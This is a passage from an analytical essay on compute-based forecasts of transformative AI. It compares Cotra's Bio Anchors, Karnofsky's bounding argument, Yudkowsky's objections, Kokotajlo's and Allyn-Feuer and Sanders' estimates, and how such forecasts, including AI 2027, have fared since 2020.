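A calculation shows how a loop can save that much time, and why it can't save much more unless it starts early. If effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, it takes nearly 32 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. Suppose AI is too weak to speed up the first six orders, then doubles the number gained each year. The first six take nearly 16 years and the last six take nearly 8, for a total of just under 24. If AI becomes useful to researchers only for the last two orders, the same doubling saves less than three years.

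Davidson's forecast still assumes a single pathway. He changed how fast developers are assumed to progress along it, which moved the median ten years earlier without adding another pathway.

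## Was the Bio Anchors date meant as a median or as a bound?

Cotra estimated when one very large training run could produce transformative AI, knowing that developers might reach it some other way. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) quotes at length from her report's section on that possibility. Cotra first argued that her dates should be too late, then gave reasons to doubt this, and offered them as a rough median. Her readers disagreed about whether to treat the forecast as a median, a bound or neither.

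### Cotra's own reading

Cotra's first argument relies on the rule that a technology arrives when the earliest route to it succeeds. By the time developers can afford the large training run, somebody has plausibly built transformative AI by that route or by a cheaper one, such as a new kind of AI or many specialised systems spread through the economy. If the large run would work, and if Cotra correctly estimated the probability that it would be affordable by each year, transformative AI was more likely by each year than her figures implied.

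Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra thought a transition driven by many interacting systems might be more likely than one driven by the large run. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the large run was still informative because it seemed technically possible and resembled how developers were already building the best systems.

Cotra then argued that it was unclear whether her probabilities were too low overall, because many of the other distortions made them too high. She also treated each anchor as covering many unknown ways of solving the problem at about that difficulty, not only the one she had described. Her probabilities therefore already partly accounted for other routes, and a reader who raises them to allow for those routes counts some of them twice.

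She concluded that her figures were best read as "a rough central estimate", neither especially cautious nor especially bold. She admitted that she had combined in her head many considerations that a fuller analysis would handle separately. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought her probabilities were too low, partly because they gave more weight to the anchors that required the least computation.

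Cotra thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI for years as early as 2025, because developers would have had little time to prepare data, test systems or satisfy regulators even if they could afford the computation. She thought it underestimated the chance for years as late as 2075, because somebody would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

Both corrections can apply without moving the median. In the table, the first column of percentages is Cotra's forecast, and the next two are invented. The last column assumes the large run and the other routes are independent.

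| Year | Large run affordable | Everything else ready, if affordable | Another route has worked | Transformative AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 10% | 50% | 2% | 7% |
| 2052 | 50% | 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 2100 | 80% | 95% | 50% | 88% |

The corrected forecast is lower in 2031, higher in 2100 and unchanged in 2052. The median stays at 2052 only because the invented figures make the two corrections equal in that year. Cotra judged that the two corrections roughly cancelled but did not calculate either.

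In her AXRP interview, she described the date on which the computation becomes affordable as a concrete stand-in "that we can get a median for". Asked whether errors from factors outside the model were larger than the uncertainty inside it, she said she thought they were considerable but smaller, since the model's estimate of the required computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. That range corresponds to about 40 years at the growth rate of 3.6-fold a year used in the gap formula. Her answer is believable, because adding a second equal route in the earlier hypothetical example moved the median by only nine years. However, the median could still be wrong, even with a wide range around it.

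Cotra had limited confidence in the exact figures in any case. When she invited comments on the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she said that she had focused on the method's structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### Karnofsky's argument for bounds

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the Bio Anchors report but still found it useful. He wrote that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks. He expected specialised systems to take over broader work gradually, with no single "master run" at the end.

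He contrasted Bio Anchors with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature and so gives a best guess. Bio Anchors omits known influences that will almost certainly matter, so he thought it could not pinpoint the most likely year, but could show which beliefs about the date are hard to defend.

He argued that by 2060, developers would be able to afford training runs as large as almost anyone could argue they needed, using models ten times the size of a human brain. They would also have had about 40 years to improve algorithms, collect data and solve other problems, so he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI did not exist by then. By 2100, developers could afford even the computation in the evolution anchor, and he would be significantly surprised if transformative AI did not exist.

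He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He could sympathise with estimates between 25% and 75% for 2060, but found it hard to see how anyone could justify a figure outside that range.

Karnofsky was therefore mainly setting bounds on the probabilities that a reasonable person could hold. He gave no upper bound on the arrival date of transformative AI, and he left a one-in-three chance that it would still not exist by 2100.

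Cotra's report gave an almost 80% probability of transformative AI by 2100. If he had relied on the bound alone, his own figure should have been higher, but it was 67%. The difference came from what he called the burden of proof. On most subjects, if he would be mildly surprised by something not happening, he would give it a 60–65% chance of happening. He reduced this to 50% for transformative AI because it is such an extraordinary claim. This discount moved his median later, countering the bound's effect of moving it earlier, but he had no formula for the discount's size.

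Loose bounds were good enough for him because Open Philanthropy could decide what kind of work to fund without knowing whether the median was 2045 or 2060. Cotra told AXRP that the most important question for the foundation was whether transformative AI had a serious chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, it could fund work aimed at particular laboratories and types of AI. If there had been no plausible story in which transformative AI arrived within 30 years, it would have cared more about slower projects, such as working with high school students.

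### Can money buy the missing steps?

A bound also has to include every cost, and Bio Anchors did not estimate the cost of the data and practice environments a model would need. Two readers argued about this gap in the comments on Karnofsky's reply. One thought data might be a much tighter limit than computation. GPT-3 could learn from the huge amount of text people had already written, but no comparable collection existed for many harder tasks.

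The other reader answered that developers could usually buy data. A company that spent $10 billion on computation could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 trained professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each. The first reader accepted that this would work for translations or labelled videos, but doubted that anyone knew what data would teach the most important skills.

The two kinds of omission affect the date very differently. Adding 10% to the cost of the run delays the date by about a month at 3.6-fold annual growth. But if nobody knows how to create the right data, no budget is large enough and the bound fails. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends less on the price of data than on his expectation that researchers would solve such problems within 40 years.

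### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the report had almost no value for predicting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He uses the term to mean AI with human-level abilities across many subjects. He made his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

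He argued that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of available computing power, but they have no good measure of the second factor and know almost nothing about the third. He thought ignorance of any one of the three was enough to ruin the forecast.

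In his view, biology could not fill the gap because a machine would use computation very differently from a brain or from evolution. He compared the method to noting that a brain runs on 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year computers can draw 20 watts. Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power and had begun to match animals with similar power consumption. He thought the record for computation was closer to this.

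Yudkowsky objected to the bound because the design whose cost was estimated might not work at any size. He thought a model with GPT-3's exact design, enlarged to the supposed size of a brain, would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. The date when somebody could afford to train it would then set no limit on the arrival date, and T1, in the notation used earlier, would be infinite.

He objected to the median because developers look for the cheapest and quickest method, and would find one whose cost the forecaster could not estimate. If AGI came in 2040, he expected it to come by "some route that you don't know how to take". Researchers had changed methods before, and a forecaster in 2007 could not have estimated the cost of the methods of 2020. In 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody had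 a standard way to get better results from one enormous model.

Cotra's model already assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that a smooth rate of improvement misrepresents a change of method. He calculated that this rate implied a gain of about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using 2006 methods and 50 times as much computation should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because deep neural networks hardly worked at all in 2006. An average rate measured on tasks that researchers can already do does little to predict when a new method will make another task possible.

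Karnofsky disagreed with both objections but treated them as matters of judgement. He didn't expect GPT-3's exact design to be sufficient, but thought something fairly similar was a strong contender, especially with decades of further work. He also thought it was a mistake to expect with any confidence that a new method would dominate by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade. Cotra had also considered other methods in her section on different paths.

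### Can a forecast be too late without being a bound?

Yudkowsky had an imaginary Open Philanthropy raise a good objection to his position. If the pathway behind the estimate might not work, its date is not an upper bound, so he seems to have no grounds for calling that date predictably too late. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this and separated his two claims. He learned very little about the date from the biological estimate, and his separate view of AI led him to think the report's dates were too late.

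Those claims are consistent. If the first route never works, the arrival date depends entirely on the others, which may still succeed early. However, the second claim needs its own evidence about those routes. Yudkowsky expected methods that need less compute for the general reason that knowledge accumulates, but he said he knew much less about how soon they would come. He declined to name a median year, though he acknowledged his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

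His case against using the report as a bound is therefore stronger than his case for an earlier date. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, but that most of the assumptions the report's contemporaries had challenged had held up.

### Platt's Law

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date itself. He cited a rule, which he attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had mentioned the rule in a 1993 speech, whose abstract predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Bio Anchors was long and full of calculations, but its median of about 2050 was also roughly thirty years after its publication in 2020. Yudkowsky suspected that adjustable inputs had let the forecasters reach a number that sounded reasonable.

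Karnofsky first disputed the pattern, replying that he thought a trend line through past forecasts would not follow Platt's Law closely and would put a forecast made in 2020 more than thirty years ahead. A reader who fitted such a line found the same, but also found that the law looked much better after removing forecasts later than 2100. The median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky also pointed out that people who had used the report reached different dates. His own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less.

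Karnofsky then argued that "a few decades" might have been a good answer all along. He took Moravec's 1988 forecast to be 2010–2020, about a decade earlier than Moravec later recalled for a $10,000 machine. Karnofsky thought even those dates would look impressive if transformative AI arrived around 2060, because the common view in 1988 was that it was nowhere near. They would look better still if it arrived as early as Yudkowsky expected.

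This second reply assumes that modern forecasts are about right, so it can't support them, as Karnofsky acknowledged. It does show that a forecast isn't discredited just because it belongs to a long line of similar ones. A better test of Platt's Law is whether the forecast date gets later as time passes. If every trend in Bio Anchors continued as projected, someone repeating the calculation in 2030 would still get about 2052, which would then be 22 years away. The law would apply only if forecasters kept changing the inputs to restore the 30-year gap.

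Even if Yudkowsky was right about where the Bio Anchors date came from, that would not show the date was too late, because a date chosen for sounding reasonable could be too early or too late.

### A trillion times more computing

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, tried to make the bound more convincing by describing several ways to use the same computing power. His essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) takes its title from the abbreviation for orders of magnitude. He imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016 and asked what researchers could have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas of the time. He suggested five projects:

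- A giant game-playing agent that also learns from text.
- A much larger successor to GPT-3, with many copies dividing up difficult problems.
- A simulation of evolution that breeds intelligent creatures.
- Detailed physical simulations that search for new engineering designs.
- An artificial brain, based on scans of a real one and then adjusted by training.

A trillionfold increase would take GPT-3's training run to 10^35 FLOP, close to the middle of Cotra's range. Kokotajlo was much more confident than Cotra that this would be enough to train transformative AI, so he expected it sooner. He regarded the medium-horizon anchor as a soft upper bound on the compute required.

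His projects are closer to separate routes than Cotra's anchors are, because more than one could work. But they all need the same computing power, so having several projects mainly increases the chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough. It doesn't make that much computing power affordable any sooner.

The projects may also fail together. Suppose each has a 30% chance of success. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that all five fail because they lack the same essential idea, and that otherwise each has an independent 60% chance of success. Each project still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5), or 49%. Kokotajlo's list is persuasive only to someone who doubts that the projects share such a weakness. Imagining each success in detail can also lead people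 to overestimate its probability, as it did with Tetlock's experts.

In a later exchange, Kokotajlo told Karnofsky that there were many alternative paths to a decisive AI breakthrough by 2036, and that all of them would fail only if several unlikely things happened. Karnofsky replied that people could have listed alternative paths in 1970 or 1990 too, though none led to transformative AI within 15 years. Kokotajlo answered that deep learning had since produced several methods that already worked to some degree, and that the largest networks were approaching the size of a brain. Karnofsky accepted that model size mattered but did not think it raised the chance above 50%. A long list of paths is therefore weak evidence without separate reasons to think some of them are close to working.

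### Ten steps and a chance below 1%

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for an Open Philanthropy competition. They listed ten conditions that had to hold by 2043 for AI to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They then estimated the chance of each condition, given that the earlier ones held.

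| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
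| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five conditions alone give 1.1%, so the result does not depend mainly on wars or regulation.

The main objection is that multiplying the probabilities of so many steps makes almost any outcome look unlikely. Yudkowsky had earlier called this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people list many stages, give each too low a probability, and forget that developers can find another way past a stage, as the plutonium project did.

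Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They answered that their conditions applied to any route, because they had not specified an algorithm. They did assume, and defended at length, that AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary semiconductor chips. They also said they had properly allowed for the relationships between steps. For example, they thought a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than the world of 2023, but would also face a higher risk of war.

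This answers the charge of faulty multiplication but leaves open whether every condition is necessary. Robots are necessary for their target but may not be for Cotra's, which requires only an enormous effect on the economy. Removing the robot condition raises the product to just 0.7%. The three lowest chances matter more, because if fast learning, cheap operation and expanded production were each given 80%, the product would be about 7%. The lowest, 16% for cheap operation, depends on how much computing human-level work takes, which Cotra also had to estimate. Anyone who expects a much cheaper design will reject the 16% as too low.

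### The premises behind each position

Each side has to assume something about how likely rival routes are to succeed. The table assumes Cotra was right that the large run had a 50% chance of being affordable by 2052. Because the run could still fail, the table shows how likely success by some other, independent route would have to be for 2052 to remain the median.

| Chance the large run works once affordable | Chance it has worked by 2052 | Chance needed from other routes |
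|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 44% |

Reading 2052 as an upper bound on the median requires accepting something close to the top row, where any rival pathway makes the median earlier. Cotra reads the date this way in her first argument, which depends on the large run working and on her cost estimate leaving out nothing important. Karnofsky needed only a weaker premise, that either the large run or something developed in the meantime would probably work within 40 years. Kokotajlo tried to show with his five projects that the top row's premise holds for somewhat less computation.

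Yudkowsky belongs near the bottom row. To expect AGI before 2052 from there, he needed to give other routes a chance of more than 44%, but he did not estimate any of them. Cotra's central estimate fits every row in which the chance from other routes matches the last column. It therefore requires the least confidence in the large run, but relies most on the assumption that errors in opposite directions are about the same size.

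Allyn-Feuer and Sanders needed a different premise, that every route to transformative AGI must meet their conditions. If every route requires cheap enough computing, and the chance of getting it is 16%, then the chance of transformative AGI is at most 16%. That limit no longer holds if even one plausible route avoids the condition.

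## How have compute-based AI forecasts fared since 2020, beside scenarios and mixed methods?

No transformative AI had arrived by late 2026, so nobody can yet measure the error in Cotra's median forecast of 2052. Evaluators can check the inputs to her forecast, such as growth in spending, and markers of progress, such as the tasks AI systems can do. Even if the inputs are accurate, the date could still be wrong, because the amount of computing a transformative model needs is still a guess.

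### The inputs

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's model with growth rates that Epoch AI had estimated from the industry's record since 2020. Astral Codex Ten used his figures in 2026 to score Cotra's Bio Anchors. Cotra and Davidson both came close on spending and the price of computation, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. They made a smaller error by leaving out the length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithms. Cotra expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more productive each year, while Epoch AI's figure is about 200%, or a threefold gain.

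In Alexander's comparison, the forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Both figures include gains from algorithms. Computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with about 2.8-fold in the forecasts, and algorithms contributed a further threefold gain. On a logarithmic scale, underestimated progress in algorithms accounts for about three quarters of the forecasts' shortfall.

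The size of the error depends on the years and the model. Crox's own comparison shows a larger error, with 2.5-fold growth in Davidson's model against about 12-fold in reality. Cotra's forecast is closer if the test covers only 2020 to 2025, when she expected spending to rise fastest. In the earlier three-period reconstruction of her forecast, effective compute grows 4.9-fold a year in those years. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would still have produced nearly 50 times as much effective compute by 2025 as the reconstruction implies.

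### What the errors do to the date

The earlier gap formula gives 21.6 years to gain twelve orders of magnitude. The table repeats the calculation with one or both growth rates corrected.

| Rates used | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Computation corrected | 4.6× | 18.0 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13.0 | 2033 |
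| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes most of the difference, which supports Alexander's view that one parameter caused most of the error. However, assuming constant growth ignores the limit on spending. In the three-period reconstruction, if algorithms improve by 200% a year and Cotra's other assumptions stay the same, the gap closes in 2034 instead of 2050.

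Davidson's full model originally predicted automation of the whole economy in about 2040. When Crox put in the new growth rates alone, the date moved to late 2034. Crox then also cut the computation required, from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. The two changes together gave 2030, which is the result Astral Codex Ten reported.

Crox got the lower requirement by guessing that AI systems of late 2024, which he put at around 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude, so a system already at 2.5% needed a little over five more. With both changes, the central date was late 2028. Crox's scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

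Crox rightly considered the second change more debatable than the first. The growth rates are estimates of past events, while the 2.5% is a judgement about how useful a chatbot is to a researcher, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. Only about half of the correction comes from the record since 2020, so agreement between the corrected model and today's popular dates is weaker evidence than it looks.

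### How fast algorithms improve

If Cotra had kept the image-recognition study's rate of 68% a year instead of lowering it to 30%, the gap formula would have given 2038, about three and a half years earlier. A rate of 200% would have moved the date another five years earlier.

Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the large efficiency gains, whereas a task at the limit of what AI can do leaves much more room for improvement. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had expected progress on a transformative task to be slower.

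The figure of 200% is also uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to efficiency improving by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. If computation grew at the measured rate, the twelve-order gap would close between 2029 and 2035 across that range.

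Some researchers now think even the top of that range is too low. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took part in an online exchange about "catch-up" progress, the rate at which it gets cheaper to match something AI can already do. Both sides thought threefold a year was too low, and one side estimated 10 to about 30 times a year.

At 30 times a year, the gap would have closed around the beginning of 2026. Since no transformative AI appeared, either that rate is too high for this purpose or the requirement is above 10^35 FLOP. The rate is probably too high, because developers can match an existing model with less compute partly by training a smaller one on its output, which doesn't help anyone build the first model at a new level. Forecasting an arrival date requires the rate at the frontier, which is harder to measure.

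### Which anchors the trend has passed

Faster growth also changes when developers reach each of Cotra's anchors. The table starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and assumes constant growth.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Reached at 3.6× a year | Reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
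| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

By this rough estimate, developers have already passed the median of the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, which fits the 5% weight Cotra gave it. The other five anchors remain untested, and the later dates in the last column assume spending that companies may be unwilling or unable to sustain. If growth did continue, the situation Karnofsky's bound rests on, in which developers can afford almost any training run, would arrive in the 2030s instead of around 2060.

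Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed, because AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds or even hours and still aren't transformative. That conclusion is premature, because Cotra's horizon is the length of each try *during training*, not the length of the tasks a model can later do. A model that learned from short tries and then completed hour-long tasks would be evidence that short tries are enough. Developers also haven't reached 10^32 FLOP, the computation required under this anchor.

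His claim that the choice of anchors mattered less than critics expected is better supported. The highest and lowest anchors roughly offset each other, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely have changed the forecast.

### Who saw the problem

The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that Bio Anchors, though elaborate, depended on one assumption, that Moore's Law, the long-run fall in the price of computation, would continue. He also mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers, which turned out to matter more than his main argument. Alexander, who quotes him, thinks he was wrong about Moore's Law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak numbers.

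Hobbhahn published his own version of Bio Anchors in 2022, with two more years of data. His best-guess median for transformative AI was 2036. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years, a gain of about 54% to 70% a year, which was faster than Cotra's rate but far short of 200%. He also assumed that a transformative model would need fewer operations per second than Cotra thought, and he gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. His median was earlier than Cotra's partly because he lowered the requirement, and the record since 2020 can't yet confirm that change.

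Hobbhahn criticized Cotra for fixing core variables at single values. Suppose Cotra had instead given equal chances to improvements of 30% and 200% a year. At the higher rate, developers in the three-period reconstruction gain 9.8 orders of magnitude by 2031, which they would otherwise reach in about 2041. Interpolating between her 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052 gives roughly 30% by 2041. Averaging 10% and 30% gives a 20% chance by 2031. Using a distribution would have doubled her probability of transformative AI by 2031, but her median would still have been later than that.

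Critics of these models argued for both earlier and later dates, so the success of her critics does not show that critics in general were better forecasters. Trent Kannegieter's review of Davidson's report, posted with Davidson's encouragement, gave five arguments for *later* dates. His conclusion may still prove right, since the arrival date is open, but the inputs have so far favoured those who expected faster progress.

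### A new route or the same one?

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train these models partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and the models do better when they use more computation on each question, but Bio Anchors addressed neither of these changes.

This is arguably a new route. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Meanwhile, the largest training runs may have stopped growing for a time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo, estimated that no leading company had conducted a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.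 The group stressed that it was very unsure, because companies no longer publish such figures. If it is right, AI improved for about a year while the compute used in the largest training runs, the main input to the Bio Anchors forecast, hardly grew.

Comparing 14 points with 6 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because companies put their best people and most of their effort into reasoning models once they saw that the models worked.

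Spending more on each answer can bring forward the date an AI capability arrives. In an invented example, a company can improve its model's answers either by paying an extra $9 billion for a larger training run or by letting the model work ten times as long, which raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 10 cents. Letting the model work longer is cheaper for fewer than 100 billion answers. A company serving the whole world might prefer the larger run, but the arrival date depends only on when somebody first gets the result.

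Even so, reasoning models look more like a change to one step of the existing pathway than a rival pathway. A rival could succeed even if the large training run failed, but reasoning models depend on that run. Developers first train a large network on text, using the same chips, and then add the new training. The plutonium project similarly remained the same project after replacing its coolant and its chemistry.

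Alexander also thinks the change is too small to be the kind of new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected to overturn the forecast. His opponents reply that getting more from a model without a much larger training run is exactly what Yudkowsky meant, since it changes what developers get for their money. Both descriptions are reasonable, but reasoning models can't explain most of Cotra's error under either one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that algorithms were already improving about threefold a year before reasoning models existed.

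If transformative AI arrives around 2030, the date in Bio Anchors will have been too late mainly because Cotra misjudged the resources deep learning would need, not because researchers found another method. Yudkowsky had expected an early arrival either because deep learning would succeed sooner than the report forecast or because researchers would replace it. The evidence so far favours the first explanation, which supports his expectation of an earlier date but not the argument that an unforeseen method would bring it about.

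The distinction also matters for improving future forecasts. Better data on one trend in the modelled pathway would have removed much of the apparent error, even without listing any alternative pathways.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a single detailed story, told month by month, in which a fictional company fully automates its coding in 2027 and AI reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Unlike most scenario writers, the project included dated figures so that it could check its forecasts later.

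The AI Futures Project reports the result as a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story. For example, in the story, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is a third of the predicted pace. The overall pace for 2025 was about 65%. The table gives some individual results.

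| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the graders average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing, which mostly kept pace with the forecast, so a simple average of all 15 gives 75%. The group averaged by category because it thought capabilities mattered more than chips. The group also rated most of the story's descriptions as on pace, including its account of AI agents that were useful but unreliable. The group was grading its own work, though it published the individual results.

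The story's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. If progress runs at 65% of the story's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group moved its estimate later still, to mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing and staff to slow.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, and used 75% as an example. Part of the rise came from a change in measures rather than faster progress. The graders dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where the story had done badly, and some predictions about computing. They also recorded a clear miss. In the story, China's government brings its AI companies together in a national project in mid-2026, but as far as they could tell, this had not happened.

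By the same measure, growth of 10.7-fold a year is 1.85 times Cotra's pace of 3.6-fold in Bio Anchors on a logarithmic scale, and about 1.5 times the faster pace she expected for 2020 to 2025. Growth has exceeded the Bio Anchors forecast by about as much as it has fallen short of the AI 2027 forecast. Cotra's forecast is the more impressive, at least for the inputs, because she was looking five years ahead with GPT-3 as the best model available, while AI 2027 mostly had to look a few months ahead in a boom already under way.

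AI 2027 also did not depict its authors' median forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, expected a superhuman coder in 2030, three years later than in the scenario. Anyone who evaluates the scenario as a forecast is therefore testing a claim that not all of its authors made.

### Task length, coding speed and revenue

The model behind AI 2027 relied heavily on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time or, by a stricter standard, 80% of the time. This length has grown exponentially, and Thomas Kwa, who worked on the measurements, still stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. If that trend continued, the length would reach 167 working hours, about a month of work, in 2030.

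AI 2027's forecasters thought the doublings would get faster. Their reason is respectable, because an AI that could do everything people do would have no maximum task length, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. But the arithmetic of such a curve is treacherous. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

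5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + ... = 5 / 0.1 = 50 months.

The curve reaches infinity in just over four years, wherever it starts. Getting from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes 27 months. If AI systems could manage only one-minute tasks today, it would take 38 months, so a starting point 60 times lower delays the result by less than a year. With constant five-month doublings, the same lower starting point would delay it by two and a half years.

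The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). He argued that the forecasters had little evidence for the accelerating curve and that their results barely depended on what AI could currently do. He also found that a graph they had shared did not match their model. The forecasters defended acceleration as plausible but accepted that the graph was wrong. The error also affects the forecast's grade, because by METR's 80% measure, progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the original graph.

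The group has since built a new model, but Kwa finds that it has the same weakness. Varying a single parameter, for how the difficulty of doubling changes, can move the predicted arrival of an "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating that parameter. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

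In its August update, the AI Futures Project agreed that task length had serious faults as a guide. Nobody knows which length corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about acceleration. It therefore added two other ways of estimating the requirement, one from revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. It gives the most weight to the speed-up. In a simplified version, the excess over normal speed grows exponentially, so

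months = doubling time × log2((target speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1)).

Kokotajlo uses a current speed-up of 2 and a target of 20, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. That excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table keeps his target and doubling time but varies the current speed-up, counting from August 2026.

| Current speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Months | Automated Coder |
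|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

METR believes its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably give figures that are too high. A 75-fold difference in the starting excess moves the date by only two and a half years, much less than it would under a linear trend. But the date depends heavily on the doubling time, which comes largely from the same staff surveys.

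Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on task length, speed-up and revenue gave him almost the same date, and he offers this as some reason for confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the parameters. The group concedes that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views.

Like Cotra's anchors, the three measures are alternative estimates of the same requirement, so the method still isn't a multi-pathway forecast. The group also forecasts only what would happen if developers moved as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow down, a late arrival won't show whether the forecast was wrong, as happened with ERDA's fusion schedules.

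### Panels and prediction sites

Some well-known panels of forecasters have predicted slower AI progress than the trend, although group forecasts should in principle benefit from letting each member allow for any route that seems plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

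One event that happened despite a forecast probability of 8.6% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but both groups also gave too little probability to the scores that AI reached on three other tests. This suggests that forecasters can underestimate the speed of AI progress even when they don't assume a particular pathway.

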